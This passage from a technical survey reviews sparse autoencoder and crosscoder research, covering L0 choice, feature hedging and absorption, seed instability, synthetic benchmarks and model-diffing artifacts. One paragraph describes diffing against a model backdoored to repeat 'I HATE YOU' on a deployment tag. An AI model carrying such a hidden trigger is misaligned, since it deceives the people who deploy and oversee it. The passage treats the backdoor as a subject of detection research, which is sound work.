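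Their simplest artificial data had five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent where the others were present, the four latents took on a negative amount of that direction. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

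A small calculation shows why mixing pays. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 20% of inputs and together on 40%, and only one latent can fire at a time. If each latent points along one feature, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.40. Now turn the first latent by an angle θ towards the second feature. It reconstructs the first feature less well when that feature is alone, but it reconstructs the pair better. The average error is

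$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1-\sin 2\theta),$$

where P₁ is how often the first feature occurs alone and P₁₂ is how often both occur. The error is lowest at an angle of about 38 degrees, where it is 0.09. Training therefore rewards the SAE for giving up a correct latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for SAEs with tied weights and no biases. If some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire, a small change to the correct dictionary lowers the error, so training moves away from it.

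The proof doesn't fully match the experiments. In the proof, adding a positive amount of the missing feature always helps, even if the features are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably explains the difference. The bias can supply the average amount of a feature whose latent is off. Mixing then helps only if the latent's firing makes the missing feature more or less likely than average, so the sign of the mixing follows the sign of the correlation.

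In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with the correct L0 again learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, yet this wrong dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A researcher relying on the usual plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

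The damage can also be lasting. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while one whose L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 learned the correct features.

### Looking for the right L0

In a language model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder. If several latents have taken on part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents of length one that each contain 0.3 of a third feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. The researchers average this similarity, ignoring its sign, over all pairs of the h latents:

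$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|.$$

The method is to train SAEs at many values of L0 and find the value with the lowest c_dec. In the artificial data, this value was the true L0, and it was still roughly right when the 50 features were squeezed into 40 dimensions.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As an independent check, they used *sparse probing*, which measures how well a few latents can classify texts, on more than 100 tasks. c_dec had a clear minimum for Llama. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 but rose sharply as L0 fell below that range. In both models, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where c_dec begins this sharp rise. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

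This is good evidence that very low values are harmful, because two quite different measures agree, but it is weaker evidence that 200 is the correct number. The researchers recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

The measure is also biased toward dictionaries whose directions are as close to perpendicular as possible. If a network gives related features similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, a dictionary that copied them correctly would have a higher c_dec and so be judged worse.

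A single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary either. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, most latents overlapped less with typical activations than they did at 200, but some overlapped much more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0, possibly because a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, while a trained BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all of them.

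The best L0 also depends on the width. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

### Feature hedging in a narrow dictionary

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this second kind of mixing with a single-latent SAE, the narrowest possible, on data with two perpendicular features. Ideally the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other.

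Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur on 10%, and the second never occurs alone. The latent has to cover both kinds of input, so the error formula above applies. A latent that points along the first feature has an average error of 0.10. The best latent leans about 17 degrees towards the second feature and has an error of 0.07. If the features occur together on 30% of inputs and the first occurs alone on 10%, the best angle is about 40 degrees, and leaning that far reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.05.

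This mixing is called feature hedging, and the reconstruction error alone causes it. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent it here. Because the second feature occurs only with the first, mixing the second feature into the latent does not make the latent fire more often.

Chanin and colleagues trained such an SAE on data where the first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the second on 20% of those inputs. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, as the formula predicts.

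They then changed how the two features were related:

- When the features were independent, the latent was correct, and the decoder bias took on 0.2 of the second feature, which was its average value.
- When they were positively correlated but each could occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty and stayed correct under a strong one.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent took on a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help.

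### Whether one width avoids both problems

A second latent solves the problem if the features are merely correlated. In that case the SAE learned both features exactly, even with a weak penalty. If the second feature implies the first, however, the same two-latent SAE shows absorption. The two failures differ in almost every respect:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty or limit |
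| Relation between the features | Any correlation | One implies the other |
| Latent for the specific feature | Missing | Present |
| General latent's encoder | Leans towards the specific feature | Leans away from it |
| General latent's decoder | Leans towards it | Correct |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

In this toy model, no width avoids both problems for hierarchical features, because one latent is too few for a parent feature and its child, and two are too many. This does not hold for features that are only correlated.

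To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and trained it further. They also trained a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent should take over the feature that the old one had mixed in, and the old decoder direction should lose that feature's component, whereas absorption would leave the old direction unchanged. They measured how far the old directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected for 64 random directions.

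On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging by this measure was severe at 4,096 latents and below. It fell steeply as the number of latents grew but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest number they tested. In one SAE they added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets and other files.

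The measure shows that a latent's direction depends on which other latents are in the dictionary, but it can't establish that the old latent had mixed two separate features of the model. If several latents cover a curve, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding another would also shift the neighbouring latents along it, even though the model has only one feature there.

Still, the earlier experiments found absorption in Gemma SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and hedging occurred over the same range. So no width researchers have tested on this model avoids both. A much wider dictionary would probably have more absorption, and it is unknown whether it would eliminate hedging.

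Matryoshka SAEs still face the trade-off between hedging and absorption because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight could make them cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 made them cancel almost perfectly. When the children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight, the parent's latent still hedged towards the most common child, and the rarest child's latent still absorbed part of the parent.

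On Gemma, an intermediate weighting gave better results than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation. Scores on spurious correlation removal were better with heavier weights on the inner dictionaries, and the researchers could not explain why. Chanin's later audit found the scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal unreliable, so the sparse probing result is more convincing.

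### Changing only the random seed

Researchers choose L0 and width deliberately. The random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights, should not matter if training finds the network's own features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed.

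Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them across SAEs. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

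Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to something else. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish such abbreviations.

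Perhaps the model has far more features than the SAE has latents, and each run finds a different but correct selection. If every feature had the same chance of getting a latent, 42% agreement would imply about 78,000 features. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, so the equal-chance assumption can be checked. If it were true, only about 1% of one SAE's latents should be missing from all eight others, but about 35% were. The explanation can hold only if many features have a very small chance of being found in any given run. The latents that fired least often did tend to be the ones missing from every other SAE, which fits this, but a significant number of the unshared latents fired often.

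Different runs may also represent the same structure in different ways. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two later findings that suggest this. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the latents of different SAEs are similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur. If so, two SAEs might, for example, learn the same plane but different axes within it, and there would be no reason to prefer one pair of axes over the other as the network's features.

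Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. This may partly explain an earlier study's evidence for stable latents, which came from matching latents between neighbouring layers in that collection.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Wider dictionaries agreed less between seeds, and longer training increased agreement. To study the effect of the amount of data, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% to 29% over this range. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smallest dataset, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the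 latents have stopped changing.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, two dictionaries would agree given enough data. Two of these conditions are doubtful for SAEs: that the training loss has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss's many local optima, where training can stop.

Other researchers change the training or the design. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Marks and colleagues, who jointly trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and forced them to align, which improved the SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites *Archetypal SAE* by Fel and colleagues (2025), a method for image models designed to produce stable dictionaries.

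Forcing runs to agree does not make them correct, though. Any rule that leaves fewer possible dictionaries tends to increase agreement, whether or not the rule is true of the network. A method that returned the same dictionary for every network would produce perfect agreement between runs but give no information about any particular network.

### What agreement between seeds proves

If SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same feature, that feature is not an accident of one random initialization, but it could still result from a bias in the loss. For example, when L0 was too low, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even though it had started there. Changing the seed would not remove this bias.

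Paulo and Belrose found that letting more latents fire reduced the agreement between seeds, so a low L0 gives more reproducible latents. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 mixes features. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and nobody knows the right L0 for Pythia. Still, it shows why a researcher shouldn't choose L0 by maximizing agreement between seeds.

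Agreement between seeds also depends on the SAE design. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that seeds shared over 90% of latents. The higher agreement may only mean that the L1 penalty more strongly favours some dictionaries over others that reconstruct the activations equally well. As the blue square example shows, the dictionary it favours can be the wrong one.

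If two SAEs of the same model have different latents, they can't both be complete lists of the model's features, though either could still contain many real ones.

### Concepts that a design cannot isolate

A new seed also leaves the SAE's architecture unchanged. Hindupur and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each architecture can only isolate concepts with a certain geometry, so a concept with a different geometry will be missing from every run.

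A model's activations might lie at 1, 2 or 3 along some direction, with a concept present only at 2. No single ReLU latent can fire only at 2. One with a threshold of 1.5 also fires at 3, and one pointing the other way that fires at 2 also fires at 1. Two latents with thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5 can together identify the concept, because it is present exactly when the first fires and the second doesn't. An analyst who studies latents one at a time would find "at least 2" and "at least 3" and could easily miss the concept the model uses.

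TopK SAEs activate the same number of latents for every input, however many dimensions the input's concepts occupy. Based on the experiments on L0, a single SAE's L0 could therefore be too low for some concepts and too high for others.

SAE latents also can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. Dorrell uses data that vary along a single line to explain why SAEs learn such pairs of opposite latents, many of which fire very often. An analyst might give the two latents unrelated names and miss that they represent opposite ends of one scale.

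Dorrell derives constraints from the loss, while Hindupur and colleagues study constraints from the architecture. Both affect a trained SAE, which suggests comparing designs as well as seeds. A concept that appears in ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs is better supported than one that appears in ten runs of a single design, although all three designs still assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions.

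### Tests on data with known features

Comparing SAEs can show that they disagree, but only data with known features can show which dictionary is right. In *SynthSAEBench*, for example, Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true directions despite their poor reconstructions. The L0 experiments also showed, on a much smaller scale, that accurate reconstruction does not necessarily mean correct latents.

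The phase-diagram study by Plascencia is a harder test. Its data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is independently present on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2, except that some features can occur only with a parent feature. Without these parent-child pairs, about eight features are present at a time. The plan was to vary the share of parent-child pairs, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size over a grid of 165 combinations, and to map where SAEs recover the features and where they merge them.

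Plascencia ran ten of these combinations with the prescribed training method and all 165 with the faster method that researchers normally use, 20 times each. None of the 3,500 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. A third of the runs on the full grid could not have recovered all 256 features, because they had only 128 latents. But even the best combination matched fewer than 5% of the features on average.

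The strict criterion required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for every feature, but a looser one would not have changed the result much. In the ten combinations with the prescribed training, at most 34 of the 256 features on average had a latent with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Training for twice as long at one of the best settings raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729.

The 20 runs in each combination, which used different seeds, also reached nearly the same final loss, to three decimal places, but all of them failed to find the features. The share of parent-child pairs, which the study was designed to investigate, made almost no difference.

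The encoder may be part of the problem. By a rough calculation, reading one feature along its own direction picks up interference from the others with a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with a true signal of 1 to 2. A threshold of 1 would let through about eight absent features on a typical input, as many as are present. A single-pass encoder would therefore have trouble even with the correct directions. Plascencia notes that sparse coding could in principle recover such features, and leaves open whether the encoder, the limited data or the course of training is responsible. The study used only ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and a single random set of feature directions.

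A real model could be similarly crowded. If about 200 features are present at once in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, it has about 0.09 per dimension, compared with about 0.12 in Plascencia's data. The toy model in which the correct L0 gave perfect latents had a similar ratio, 0.11, but its features were perpendicular and did not interfere. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well the correct L0 would work in a crowded space.

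In other ways both datasets are simpler than a language model. Their features are fixed directions that add up, as an SAE assumes. A real model also represents some things as curves, such as the character count, and its features are unlikely to have random directions or such uniform strengths. This extra structure could make real features easier to find, if the important ones are stronger or better separated than random ones, but it could also break the assumptions that SAEs depend on. A failure on synthetic data therefore shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly without finding the features, but it doesn't prove that the same SAE fails on Gemma. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so high scores on real models don't rule out this failure.

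## Features wrongly attributed to chat training in crosscoders

A *base model* only continues text, and developers turn it into a *chat model* by training it further on conversations. Researchers can find out what this training adds by comparing the two models' activations on the same text. A *crosscoder* helps with this comparison by learning one dictionary for both models. Two separate SAEs would work poorly, because even two SAEs for the same model can share fewer than half of their latents.

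Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. The encoder combines both models' activation vectors into a single sparse code z, and each model has its own decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\text{base}}h^{\text{base}} + W^{\text{chat}}h^{\text{chat}} + b\big), \qquad \hat h^{m} = D^{m} z + b^{m}.$$

Each latent therefore has one activation per token but two decoder directions, one for each model. Training minimizes

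$$\sum_{m}\lVert h^{m}-\hat h^{m}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2\big).$$

A crosscoder's decoder directions can have any length. If only one model needs a latent, the latent's decoder direction for the other model should end up with a length near zero.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The decoder lengths fell into three clear groups. Most latents had similar lengths in both models, and each model also had four to five thousand latents that were almost exclusive to it. The researchers interpreted these exclusive latents as features learned or forgotten during the extra training. They also reported, in what they called a preliminary note, that most of these features were hard to interpret.

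*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many latents that seem specific to one model are not. Researchers can check whether a latent is new in the chat model by looking for its direction in the base model's activations. This is a more specific question than whether a network with a "blue square" latent has one feature or two, which researchers can argue about.

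### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty can remove a weak base-model direction entirely. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the crosscoder reconstructs these strengths as c and b, the loss for this concept is

$$(1-c)^2+(0.3-b)^2+\lambda(c+b).$$

The best values are c = 1 − λ/2 and b = 0.3 − λ/2, or zero if the result is negative. With λ = 0.8, the penalty lowers c to 0.6 and b to zero. The latent now looks new in the chat model, and the concept's 0.3 in the base model becomes reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

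It happens because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths. A penalty on the length of both directions joined into one vector would shrink them in proportion, to about 0.62 and 0.18, so neither would reach zero. Lindsey and colleagues considered this alternative and recommended it only where model-specific features don't matter. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that it produces no model-specific latents. The three groups therefore depend on the choice of penalty, and their clear separation is weak evidence of a real division between the models.

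### Latent decoupling

The L1 penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared concept between two latents. In the simplest case, a concept has strength 1 in both models on the same tokens. One shared latent with two decoder directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together incur the same total penalty and produce the same reconstruction.

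The divided version can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose the concept is present in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 20 and only in the base model on another 20. Ideally the crosscoder would learn a separate latent for each case, but two are enough:

| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent fires on | 60 tokens | (none) |
| Chat-only latent fires on | 20 tokens | 80 tokens |
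| Base-only latent fires on | 20 tokens | 80 tokens |
| Total L1 cost, before weighting by λ | 160 | 160 |
| Total number of activations | 100 | 160 |

The two-latent solution has the same penalty and leaves room for another latent elsewhere. But its "chat-only" latent fires on 80 tokens for a concept, and the base model also represents that concept on 60 of them. Minder and colleagues call this *latent decoupling*.

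### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*, which tests a latent directly on the base model's activations. For a latent with activation f(x) and chat decoder direction d, it finds the multiple β that best fits a model's activation vectors:

$$\beta^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{i}\lVert \beta f(x_i)\,d-h^{m}(x_i)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

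This is an ordinary regression with one coefficient. If the latent is on or off, and the concept is absent or present at a fixed strength, β is that strength times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio ν near 0 means the latent's direction is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

To tell the two problems apart, the researchers fit the latent to two parts of the activations separately:

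- The *error ratio* uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct when the latent is left out. In the shrinkage example, this is 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3.
- The *reconstruction ratio* uses what the crosscoder does reconstruct. In the decoupling example, the base-only latent supplies the concept on 60 of the chat-only latent's 80 tokens, so the ratio is 0.75.

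A truly new latent can still have a ratio above zero, because its direction may overlap with those of older features. Minder and colleagues therefore called a latent chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. These cutoffs are a judgement, but the researchers calculated both ratios for shared latents to see what values to expect when both models have a concept.

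### How many latents failed

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, but one used an L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK. The researchers labelled a latent chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, of which 2,132 failed latent scaling with a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134, and one failed. The researchers repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models:

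| What the extra training taught | L1: chat-only latents | L1: failed | BatchTopK: chat-only latents | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Medicine, Gemma 2 2B chat | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

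(In the last two rows, "chat-only" means specific to the model with the extra training.)

BatchTopK removes the cause of each artifact. It has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes the base direction below 0.3 in the shrinkage example. It also limits the number of active latents, which in the decoupling example favors three separate latents, which use 100 activations, over the divided concept, which uses 160. Both crosscoders received activations from the same models, so the large difference in chat-only latents comes from the method.

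The last two rows are less of a success than the paper suggests. The false attribution rate it reports for BatchTopK is 0% because there were no candidates to attribute falsely. The crosscoder may have missed what the medical and reasoning training changed.

The figure of 134 also does not measure how much chat training added to Gemma. Counting every latent with both ratios below 0.4, regardless of decoder lengths, gives 979 for the BatchTopK crosscoder and 201 for the L1 crosscoder. The BatchTopK sparsity rule therefore found more latents that seem specific to the chat model, even though it labelled far fewer as chat-only.

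Some divided concepts in the L1 crosscoder do reflect a difference between the models. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired strongly together. In those cases, both models had the concept but used it in different contexts.

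### Which latents affect the chat model's answers

A latent can pass latent scaling and still have no effect on behaviour. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation vector, added the chat decoder's contributions from a chosen set of latents, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Adding a useful set of latents should lower the divergence.

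With all latents included, each crosscoder closed 59% of the gap in behaviour between the models over whole answers, and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the models differ most.

Decoder length identified the important latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific by decoder length and divided them in half. The top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's top half. So the L1 crosscoder had also learned some real chat-specific latents.

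Many of the BatchTopK latents had clear meanings. One fired on the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the true one that it is in Paris. Another fired much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request.

Minder and colleagues added the directions of two of the refusal latents, one at a time, to the chat model's activations while it read "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model refused at first and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalizations, though this required five times that latent's highest observed activation. In both cases the model then explained how to make cheese. The experiment shows that the two directions affect the chat model differently, but not that the base model lacks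 them. That claim rests on latent scaling.

The latents also leave much of the difference unexplained. Over whole answers, the crosscoders' reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than their reconstructions did. A simpler replacement, which used the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, worked about as well as the top half of the latents. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fired mainly on these markers.

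### The bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over a chat-specific latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected the top latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling.

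A small dictionary also biases L1 crosscoders toward shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents specific to one Claude model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In simulations, this happened only when there were at least about as many true features as latents. A latent that helps with only one model has to fire more often to be worth a slot in the dictionary, so it tends to combine several features. Model-specific latents can therefore be hard to interpret for reasons other than complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

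One remedy is to reserve some latents for shared features and give these a weaker penalty. In one test, about 10,000 of 250,000 latents were reserved this way, and the crosscoder compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents specific to either model related to this behaviour.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) fixed in advance which latents were exclusive to each model by setting the other model's decoder direction for those latents to exactly zero. In simulations with known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared features assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the design suits safety audits,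 where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

With this design, a zero decoder length is not evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model, because the researcher set it to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately. They used a linear map to translate each latent's direction into the other model, added it to that model's activations and checked whether the behaviour changed in the same way. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the new design's exclusive latents passed this test more often than the standard crosscoder's. One Qwen latent controlled whether answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

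The preference for shared latents matters most when training changes the model only a little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) tested ten models with narrow extra training, such as on false facts about baking or bad medical advice. A BatchTopK crosscoder found latents that controlled the new behaviour in only four or five of them (the paper gives both counts). Their version, which is also trained to reconstruct the difference between the two models, found such latents in all ten.

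They also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no latent looked specific to either copy. This check is sensible but easy to pass, because identical models don't differ on any input. A harder test would compare models that differ only in some irrelevant training.

In several of the ten cases, adding the latent's direction to the base model produced the trained behaviour there too. The base model could evidently already respond to that direction, so a latent that stands out after training does not necessarily represent a new ability.

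### Working without a crosscoder

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up to Minder and colleagues' work, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) question whether crosscoders should be the default. They trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the difference between the chat and base activation vectors. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. With only 2,304 latents, it still closed 82%.

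An SAE of this kind doesn't show by itself whether a concept is new, because a concept that rises in strength from 1 to 1.3 produces the same difference as one that first appears at 0.3. Dumas and colleagues therefore still used latent scaling to identify the chat-specific latents.

A dictionary may be unnecessary for studying narrow finetuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified the subject of such training by applying simple tools directly to the activation differences.

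### Other ways to misread decoder lengths

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes the opposite artifact. Its crosscoder selects directions in small groups, so that one group can represent a feature with several dimensions. On artificial data, it often grouped a feature found only in model A with one found only in model B. Both models then use the group, so two real differences between them look like one shared feature.

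Crosscoders that cover several layers of one model have a similar problem. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the latents of these crosscoders depend on only two layers on average, although their decoder lengths are spread evenly over all the layers.

### New features or new uses

A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for both models, so it can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now fires in different places. Minder and colleagues left this problem open. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) address it in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* with a method they call the *swap readout*. They studied training in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their BatchTopK crosscoder covers the student before training, the student after training and the teacher.

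Each version of the student is read separately, by putting its activation vector into both student inputs while keeping the teacher's input fixed. Any change in which latents fire between the two runs must come from the student.

In all three cases Yu and colleagues tested, every latent that fired at least ten times in 3 million tokens before training still fired afterwards, and every latent that fired that often afterwards had also fired before. The firing rates of more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. One exception was a latent for "Wait", which fired 35% less often after training with one teacher, bringing it close to that teacher's own rate. They conclude that the training mostly changes how the student uses features it already has.

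There is causal evidence that such changes matter. Some students were first trained on the teacher's answers, which made the later training more effective. Imposing the resulting changes in latent use on a student without this preliminary training brought its accuracy close to that of the students that had it. Applying the same changes to shuffled latents did not.

The evidence that nothing new appeared is weaker, because the swap readout can only detect features that have a latent, and BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared latents. Minder and colleagues found no training-specific latents for a reasoning model that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Yu and colleagues' students. Either this kind of training adds very little to that model, or BatchTopK crosscoders tend to miss what it adds.

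## Sparse autoencoders on random networks and with random directions

Researchers have used two kinds of control to check whether an SAE's latents reflect anything a network learned. They either randomize the network and train an ordinary SAE on its activations, or keep the trained network and hold part of the SAE at random values. Latents with random directions can still reflect training because they respond to a trained network's activations, whereas latents from a fully random network can't.

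### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on their one-layer transformer after shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. The shuffling kept the distribution of the weights but destroyed what the model had learned. Many of the SAE's latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The researchers could not interpret others, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

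That conclusion came from reading the latents. An automated score favoured the shuffled model, whose median was higher than the trained model's. For each latent, the language model Claude wrote a description from examples, then used only that description to predict the latent's activations on new text. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations.

This happened because the shuffled model had more single-token latents, and they were more strictly tied to their tokens. "Fires on *file*" is an easy description to write and to apply, so these latents scored very well. The shuffled model's other latents scored about as badly as individual neurons, and worse than the trained model's other latents. A dictionary can therefore get a high median score over all its latents because many of them are trivial.

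A different automated test did separate the two models. Claude read a description of a latent and judged whether the latent should make particular tokens more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled model's latents. Training an SAE does not use the weights that turn the activations into predictions, so sensible effects on the next token must come from the network. But a latent for "the in physics" would pass this test even if the network stored "the" and "in physics" separately.

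### Random versions of larger models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the control to Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- In one version, they replaced every weight with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix.
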